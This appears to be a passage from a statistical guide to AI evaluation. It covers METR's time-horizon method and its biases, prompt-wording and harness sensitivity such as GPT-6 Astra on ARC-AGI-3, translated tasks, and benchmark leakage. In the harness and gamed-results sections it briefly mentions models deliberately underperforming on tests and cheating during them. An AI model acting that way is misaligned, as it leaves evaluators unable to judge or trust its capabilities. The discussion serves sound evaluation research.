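To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, times of 2, 3 and 9 hours have a geometric mean of 3.8 hours and an ordinary mean of 4.7. But METR excludes failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can get a short time from the few who finish. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and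 used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then chooses the h and β that make the system's results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√(family size), so that large families don't dominate. In a family of 16 tasks, each task has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family counts four times as much as a family with one task.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite.
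2. Within each family drawn, redraw its tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, redraw the system's attempts.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
5. Repeat many times, and take the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a system can't solve in order to put an upper limit on its ability, but this model solved some of the hardest ones. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But none takes longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is well beyond the longest task. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

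Even this interval may be too narrow, because it leaves out errors in the human times and uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The bootstrap also works poorly with few groups, as Qiu's tests on other benchmarks showed. The suite has 79 families, but only those with long tasks provide much information about where a strong system starts to fail.

### What a horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a four-hour task within an hour.

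An agent may consistently complete some tasks as long as its horizon and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such consistency is common across the data. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if human time were the only thing that affected success, about 60% of system-task pairs would have the same result on every attempt. The actual share was 83%.

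A time horizon also doesn't show how an agent fails within a task. Success would fall with task length if the agent had a constant risk of going wrong in each minute, or if it never went wrong midway but longer tasks included more that it couldn't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and concludes that time-horizon curves can't distinguish such cases, but repeated attempts at the same tasks can.

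A task's length is also the time it takes someone new to the project. METR's testers are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know only what is in the instructions about the project. An employee who knows the code might need half an hour for a task that takes a newcomer two hours. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

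To count as a long task, a job also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide up, because each fix may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The horizon describes performance mostly on technical tasks that a program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even in AI research, agents in October 2026 completed only 46% of tasks estimated to need two to four hours of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

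### How the shape of the curve changes the estimate

METR published a research note in March 2026 on how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. The note followed the discovery that the fitting software had mistakenly included a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve too shallow.

Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so its curve has to fit many successes on short tasks. A shallower curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. For weak systems, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short.

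Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a steep curve predicts a success rate of 99.9% on one-minute tasks, but the system solves only 90% of them. The average log-likelihood of these results is −0.69, the same as if the curve had predicted 50%. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so fitting produces a shallower curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

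METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. According to the conversion formula, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. A few failures on trivial tasks had therefore added three hours to the estimate of how long a task the model could complete.

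One remedy is to cap the predicted chance of success below 100%, as the four-parameter item response model does. METR tried multiplying every predicted chance by 0.995, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task counts less against a steep curve. It tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve in all, including some that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon. The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the model's horizon by 40%.

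To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted best. Giving each system its own slope fits that system's results more closely, but much of the extra fit is apparently noise. Several other curves did almost as well, so this test doesn't show which shape is right.

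If all systems share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system. For Opus 4.6, the two horizons are about 1.6 and 8.4 hours, so the fraction is roughly a fifth. Reporting both horizons therefore adds no separate evidence of progress when the slope is shared.

### Errors in the human times

The formula treats t as exact, but people vary widely in how long they take. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. With four timings, the geometric mean would be within a factor of about 1.6 80% of the time. When METR estimates a task's length instead of timing people, the factor is four.

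Such errors don't cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably overestimated on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. If a system solves a "20-hour" task that really takes ten hours, its estimated horizon will be too long. Errors also mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length, which makes the success rate fall more slowly as recorded length increases, so the 80% horizon tends to be too short.

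*Within-task hazards of AI agents* adds that errors in the recorded times make the curve too shallow if the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, as they would when different people attempt a task. The errors don't bias the slope if the true times scatter around the recorded one, as they might when an expert gives a whole group of tasks the same typical length.

METR can't remove the errors in the human times, so it estimated their effect by adding more error, using a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It multiplied the human times by random factors of various sizes and refitted the curve to 200 altered data sets for each size. It measured how the horizon grew with the added error, then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures in the last three rows are calculated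 from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| With a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The four methods agree much better after the correction, which suggests that part of their disagreement came from errors in the human times. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR doubled the amount of error, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%.

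METR also ran a simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't come only from badly overestimating the lengths of a few tasks.

### When longer tasks are not harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 systems. They modeled difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall, and fitted one for all the systems. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones.

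A small improvement can therefore produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose a system solves 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. Its horizon is about 8 minutes. If it improves by five percentage points on both, its horizon becomes 30 minutes, almost four times as long. On a part of the scale where the slope is 0.6, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only 40%.

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. Their curve changed the estimates most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

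They fitted the curve in two ways. The first keeps METR's method but replaces the logarithm of human time with the spline and uses a shared slope. The second is a full item response model, which predicts each task's difficulty from human time but lets task families and individual tasks be easier or harder than their length suggests. It also accounts for the correlation between repeated attempts at the same task.

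They then compared both versions with METR's shared-slope curve on task families left out of the fitting, using four measures of prediction error and three ways of weighting the families. Both versions had lower error than METR's curve in all twelve combinations. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the evidence for the new curve is strongest in that range and weaker for today's systems.

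The item response version also estimates each system's ability without converting it to human time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record relative ability well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The flat stretch also shows why an evaluator should check that human time predicts success before reporting a horizon. METR itself found a low correlation between the two on tasks that involve understanding videos. Our agent might have the same problem. It solved all three forms, which can take a person twenty tedious minutes, but it may fail a five-minute web search because its harness cuts off the page. Across those two families, success could even rise with human time, which would make the fitted horizon meaningless.

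She can start by grouping her tasks by how long they take humans and calculating the success rate in each group. If the rate falls steadily as the tasks get longer, a horizon is a reasonable summary. If it hardly changes, she should report the task families separately or use an ability scale without time labels.

### Predicting human times from the systems' results

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks don't include human times. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate them from the results of AI systems. They first fit a two-parameter item response model to METR's tasks and four other benchmarks together, which puts every task on one difficulty scale. For METR's 170 original tasks, they know the human times, so they can fit a line:

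log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept.

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. If a task with no human timing is one unit harder than a typical one-hour task, the predicted time is 2 hours and 16 minutes. A system has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so the same line can be used to convert its ability into a 50% horizon.

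Liu and colleagues report that their predictions for SWE-bench Verified agreed well with the rough time categories that engineers had assigned. They report similarly good agreement for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they compared their predictions with how long the first human team took to solve each one. They left out every Cybench task that no system had solved, because the difficulty of such tasks has no reliable upper limit. The method therefore can't provide human times for tasks that no current system can solve, which are the ones METR most needs.

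BRIDGE also estimates that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper. It presents this as independent support for METR's trend, but the support is only partly independent because METR's human times set the scale. If those times are too long for the hardest tasks, the predictions will be too long as well. The straight line also conflicts with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where tasks of 2 and 30 minutes have similar difficulties. BRIDGE would tend to predict similar times for those tasks.

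The direction of the fit also affects the estimated doubling time. Liu and colleagues predict human time from difficulty, whereas METR predicts success from human time. Liu and colleagues' line explains 81% of the variation, so predicting difficulty from human time instead would mean that each unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.7 rather than 2.26. The same growth in ability would then double the horizon about every five months instead of six.

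### The trend, and METR's update of November 2026

METR fits these curves without using the systems' release dates, then plots each system's horizon against its release date to look for a pattern. In its 2025 paper, which covered systems released up to March of that year, an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve (one that rises to infinity at a finite date).

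Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of eight. Several of the errors above mainly inflate the estimated horizons of the newest systems, which makes progress look faster than it is. If the true horizon grows eightfold in a year and the newest estimate is 50% too high, the apparent doubling time is 3.3 months instead of four.

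Longer tasks would reduce this problem by showing where the strongest systems fail, but Nguyen and Fithian expected that adding them to the suite would be difficult. A month later, on 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

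According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks should give strong systems more chances to fail, but estimates of how long they take people may be less certain. If those estimates are as uncertain as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 100 hours could easily take 25 or 400.

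The results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America suggests one reason for the gap is that developers can train systems by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but this is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

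## How prompt wording and test set-up change the estimate

METR's horizons, like all the estimates so far, describe systems working with particular instructions and software. The same system may score differently on the same tasks if the evaluator rewords the instructions or changes the software. She can treat some of these changes as another source of random error, but others belong in the description of what she tested.

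### What can change while the task stays the same

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Write a word without the letter e" or "Write a word that lacks the letter e" |
| Format | "Answer:" or "ANSWER -" |
| Order of options | The correct answer is option A or option D |
| Worked examples | None or five, and in which order |
| Language | English or Swahili |
| Answer extraction | The scorer accepts only "1,200,000", or also "1.2 million" |
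| Sampling temperature | 0 or 1 |
| Harness | Web pages arrive whole, or cut off after 2,000 words |
| Token budget | 100,000 tokens or 1,000,000 |

Even the order of options on a multiple-choice test can change the score a lot. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks option A whenever it doesn't know. It scores 100% if the correct option is always A and 60% if it never is. Shuffling the options removes this problem.

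Some changes of format alter the task itself. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text in their own words. Recognising an answer and producing one are different skills, so the evaluator shouldn't average these two scores as if they came from two wordings of one question.

Users phrase the same request in many ways, so an evaluator can sample wordings and average the scores. A firm usually picks one harness and one token budget, so the evaluator should test the system with those.

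### Early findings on format and wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts, for example by replacing a colon with a dash or "(A)" with "[A]". They kept the worked examples and their order fixed. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats on versions of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, and the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

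The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of prompt formats tried. For ten draws from a normal distribution, it averages about three standard deviations, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. That standard deviation is a modest error for a typical task, but it was enough to change comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points in another format.

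Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions. They used a language model to write about 5,000 paraphrases, checked them by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of about 6.5 million runs. On 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, scores differed between instructions by more than chance would explain. On 15 of them, at least one pair of instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. (With around 200 instructions per task there are about 20,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair will look bad partly by luck.)

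In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to say which of two words is longer. It scored 4% when the words had no quotation marks around them and 70% when they did. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 4% probably means the scorer failed to recognise the model's answers.

### How much comes from the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this happens often, and that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity in earlier work. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they compared two ways of scoring. The first uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without looking at a written answer. In the second, another language model judges whether the written answer matches the correct one.

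On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rule-based scoring gave Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when a language model judged the answers. Using the judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent between templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. So an evaluator doesn't need a language model as the judge if her rules accept every correct form of the answer.

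But stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 difficult questions from GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates. Even when the judge graded the answers, the rankings of the same four open models on that benchmark had an average correlation of 0.50 between templates.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves, which Hua and colleagues had left unchanged, and tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Average accuracy mostly changed by five points or less, but up to 23% of questions got a different result. The 23% figure overstates how often answers switched between right and wrong, because a result can also be "not attempted". On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, 21.8% of GPT-3.5's results changed. Its accuracy was 9.1% on the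 original wording and 6.8% by majority vote over the paraphrases, so correctness can have changed on at most 15.9% of questions, the sum of the two.

All 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on paraphrases of GSM8K's school maths problems than on the originals. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the question, since human reviewers didn't accept all of them as equivalent. The models may also have seen the original wording in training.

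Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*, although they also used a language model as the judge. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% when success on any wording counted, and 38.2% when it had to succeed on every wording. Thakur and colleagues conclude that strong models' scores depend most on the wording.

I don't think the 38.2% supports this. Each problem had an average of about 20 rewordings. A model that independently got each wording right 95% of the time would get the original and all 20 rewordings right for only 34% of problems. A model that starts at 93% can also lose far more than it can gain. Some of the rewordings may be faulty too. In the paper's example of a failure, the printed part of the question asks for the thickness of several books without giving any measurements, and Phi-4 replied that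 it had too little information.

Newer models and agents have mostly shown small effects:

- In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording an agent's instructions for using tools changed its accuracy at describing time series by at most 1.95 points in three domains, with no consistent direction.
- *PersistBench* (2026) measures how often models misuse stored memories. On 50 samples, paraphrasing moved Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, a difference of four samples.
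- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models what they would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. It found no reliable shift in four models over 262 reworded prompts.

The last two measure behaviour rather than skill, and none of the three involves long tasks like our agent's web research, so they are weak evidence that wording no longer matters for such tasks.

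### Adding wording to the error bar

Suppose an evaluator writes five versions of the instructions and tests each on its own random sample of tasks. The scores are 62%, 70%, 66%, 58% and 69%, with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Some of that spread comes from the wording and some from luck in which tasks each version got. To separate them, she subtracts the variance expected from chance:

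wording variance = observed variance − p(1 − p)/n,

where n is the number of tasks per wording.

| Tasks per wording | Spread expected from chance | Spread left for wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.8 points |

With 100 tasks per wording, chance would produce a spread this large about a third of the time, so she has little evidence that wording matters. With 1,000 tasks per wording, the same spread is clear evidence that it does. If she had used only the fourth wording, she would have reported 58% with an interval of 55% to 61%, which excludes the average over wordings.

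Her standard error for that average is 5.0/√5, or 2.2 points. Because she tested only five wordings, the 95% interval has to be wider than usual, about 59% to 71%. A user who writes a sixth wording could see a success rate from about 50% to 80%.

An evaluator can reduce the error without running more tasks by using more wordings. With 500 tasks and a wording spread of 4.8 points, the standard error is 5.2 points if every task uses the same wording, 3.0 if five wordings are used for 100 tasks each, and 2.1 if every task has a different wording. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar design to estimate the average performance of OpenAI's models, picking a random paraphrase for each task.

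### The same tasks under every wording

The subtraction above is wrong for most studies, because they run the same tasks under every wording. If those tasks happen to be easy, all five scores rise together, so luck in the choice of tasks adds nothing to the spread between the scores.

Suppose the five scores come from the same 100 tasks, and the system solves 55 of them and fails 25 under every wording. Only the other 20 can make the scores differ. If the system has a 50% chance of solving each of those under any wording, chance alone would spread the scores by √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points. The observed spread is 5.0 points, so subtracting the variances leaves a spread of about 4.5 points for wording instead of 1.5.

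Wordings can be compared the same way we compared two systems on the same tasks. For two wordings, the evaluator looks only at the tasks where their results differ, as Sclar and colleagues did when testing whether a ranking had really reversed. For five, she can shuffle the results among the wordings within each task, recalculate the spread, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the spread reaches 5.0.

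*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measures how often AI models give in to different kinds of pressure from a user, using a statistical model that allows each question and each wording to have its own effect. The kinds of pressure differed 2.1 times as much as wordings of the same kind did, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the differences between them.

Using the same tasks for each wording makes the effect of wording easier to detect but the overall average less certain. In our example, the average would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 2.9 if each of the 500 runs used a different task.

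Neither design separates the effect of wording from luck in individual attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task will often give a different answer when the same prompt is repeated. The evaluator should therefore run one wording several times and check whether the results vary less than they do across different wordings. Setting the temperature to zero, as Faghih and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues did, makes the answer to each prompt repeatable. But the evaluator then can't tell whether a new wording changed the model's chance of success from 90% to 10% or from 51% to 49%.

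### Estimating the whole range with PromptEval

Testing 100 prompt templates on each of 1,000 tasks takes 100,000 runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates how much performance varies across templates from a small fraction of those runs. It uses Rasch's model with templates in place of systems. Template i has a quality θᵢ, task j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − βⱼ).

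1. Pick a template with the fewest runs so far, and give it one of the least-used tasks it hasn't had yet. Repeat until the budget runs out.
2. Fit the qualities and difficulties to these results.
3. Predict the chance of success for every combination of template and task that wasn't run.
4. Calculate each template's score from its real results and its predictions, then sort the scores.

With 2,000 runs, each template gets 20 tasks. Suppose one template succeeds on 14 of them, and the fitted model predicts that it would succeed on 600 of the other 980. The template's estimated score is then 614 out of 1,000, or 61%. This is lower than its raw score of 70% because its 20 tasks were easier than average.

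Twenty results still give little information about one template, so if each θᵢ is estimated separately, noise will tend to exaggerate the gap between the best and worst templates. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version is less accurate because it has so many parameters. They can instead predict θᵢ from features of the template, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its text), so that results from one template help estimate θᵢ for similar ones. On MMLU, they report accurate estimates of the range over 100 templates with the same amount of testing as two ordinary evaluations.

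The results apply only to the templates in the pool. If 90 of the 100 are small variations on one sentence, the median reflects performance with that sentence. The formula also assumes that a good template raises the odds of success by the same factor on every task, but the paraphrase studies found that a rewording can help on one question and hurt on another.

### Reporting the mean, a low percentile or the best prompt

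Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what a user with no experience of writing prompts might get, and the 95th percentile as what an expert could achieve. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the mean for developers presenting a new model, and the best prompt for a firm building one fixed prompt into a product.

Whether models are scored on their best prompt or their average over prompts can change the conclusion completely. When Mizrahi and colleagues gave each model its best prompt on a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B came first with 74% each, but their averages over all prompts were 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best result by one minus the gap between best and average. For Falcon-7B this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 32%, though the separate figures of 74% and 17% are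 more informative.

Picking the highest-scoring prompt also inflates the estimate. If all five of our evaluator's wordings had a true success rate of 65% and she tested each on 100 tasks, the highest score would still average about 70%. She should test the chosen wording on new tasks and report that score.

For a dangerous skill, the score with the best prompt matters most, because a determined user will look for that prompt. The evaluator should report how many prompts she tried, since a short search may have missed a better one.

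### Harness and token budget: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Wording rarely moves a recent model's average by more than a few points, but a harness can move it by tens of points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules a system has to discover by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently the system plays compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

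| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 points (max) or 45 points (high). The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who tested effort with one harness couldn't predict its effect with the other.

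An earlier experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result.

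ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between developers, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with its provider's own tools. Both are reasonable tests. At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9%, which came from the Provider Adapter, and called the benchmark saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

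An evaluator shouldn't average scores across harnesses as she would across prompt wordings. The average of 62.7% and 99.9% is 81.3%, which doesn't describe any system that people would use. A firm that will run Astra with OpenAI's context management should use the 99.9% figure. A safety evaluator should too, because 62.7% would lead her to underestimate what the model can do. Even the best harness she finds gives only a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may build a better one or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

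On a small test, even a large change in score after a harness fix can be luck. Suppose our evaluator fixes the harness that cut off web pages, reruns all ten web-research tasks, and the agent's score rises from 4 to 7 with no new failures. If the fix made no difference, three changed results would all go in the same direction, up or down, one time in four. The transcripts are better evidence. If they show that the agent found all three answers in passages the old harness removed, the fix almost certainly helped.

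### Translated tasks

Translation changes a task's wording but is meant to keep its content, so an evaluator might hope to reuse difficulty estimates from English tasks for a translated test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using just over 100 AI models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted item response models separately in each language to MGSM (school maths in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (exam questions in seven).

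The table shows how closely the order of the tasks matched across languages in the three-parameter model, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranges for Global MMLU cover six subject areas.

| Property of the task | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Guessing floor | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Slope | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

Across languages, a task's difficulty carries over best and its slope hardly at all, so a task that separates strong and weak models well in English may not do so in Telugu.

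Dhar and colleagues then looked for individual tasks that had become harder or easier in translation. To account for a whole language being harder for a model, they first aligned the difficulty scales using the quarter of tasks whose difficulty rank was most stable. Of the remaining tasks, 48.3% on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU had shifted significantly compared with English. For those tasks, the shift changes a 50% chance of success by about 38 percentage points on average. Swahili had the highest share of shifted tasks on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. These results may not hold for larger models.

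The evaluator can use each task's difficulty in English as a starting guess and update it with results in the new language. She should ask a bilingual reviewer to check any task whose difficulty changes a lot, because a poor translation may have caused the change.

Comparisons between languages can also be wrong if they assume that translation leaves difficulty unchanged. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *The Masked Advantage*, a study of 13 languages and about 80 models. The models did better in English on questions that need no local knowledge. When the questions were about local culture, the models did better in the local language than that gap would predict in 98% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can access local knowledge more easily in the local language.

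However, the general questions were translated from English, and the cultural ones into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language scores on the general questions and the English scores on the cultural ones, and both errors enlarge the apparent advantage. A loss of 0.3 units of ability in each direction would add 0.6 to the advantage, which is most of what Zhang and colleagues found. Their averages for four groups of languages ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95. Native speakers checked the translations into English and kept only good ones, which should limit the error, but the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

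## Inflated and gamed results

Most of the faults in this section raise a score, whereas a new prompt or harness can move it in either direction. A model may have seen the test tasks in training, it may cheat during the test, or its developer may publish only the best of several results. A model may also fail on purpose, which lowers its score. Running more attempts doesn't average out these errors. They also differ between systems, so they can change a ranking.

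### Leaked tasks and training aimed at a benchmark

If a benchmark's tasks and answers are in a model's training data, the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a share c of the tasks has leaked and the model recalls every leaked answer. If its success probability on new tasks is p, it will score

c + (1 − c)p.

If a fifth of the tasks have leaked and models solve all of the leaked ones, a model that would otherwise score 60% scores 68%, and one that would otherwise score 20% scores 36%. The weaker model gains twice as much, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32.

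Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test tasks enter the training data. Benchmaxxing may teach a real skill, but often a narrow one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Increasing the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A large gain on one benchmark with little gain on similar ones is a typical sign of benchmaxxing.

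LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to this experiment. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts, so a gain there doesn't show how the same training would affect a model's score with human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that the two scores correlate at 98.6% across models, but training can still raise one score without raising the other.

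The clearest sign of a leak is a model writing out test tasks it wasn't given. *Benchleaking* looked for this in four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one question, and the model could keep writing after its answer. A task counted as leaked if the model wrote out the task's full question, any options or context, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

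| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked tasks marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE even reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The test tasks were almost certainly in its training data.

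It is much less clear how much the leak inflated ERNIE's score. Marking every leaked task wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this assumes that it couldn't have solved any of those tasks without the leak. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91% to 17%. The published figures imply that if we leave out the leaked problems instead, it scores 86%, compared with 92% on the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, marking the leaked questions wrong gives 14%, while leaving them out gives 97%, compared with 99% on the leaked ones.

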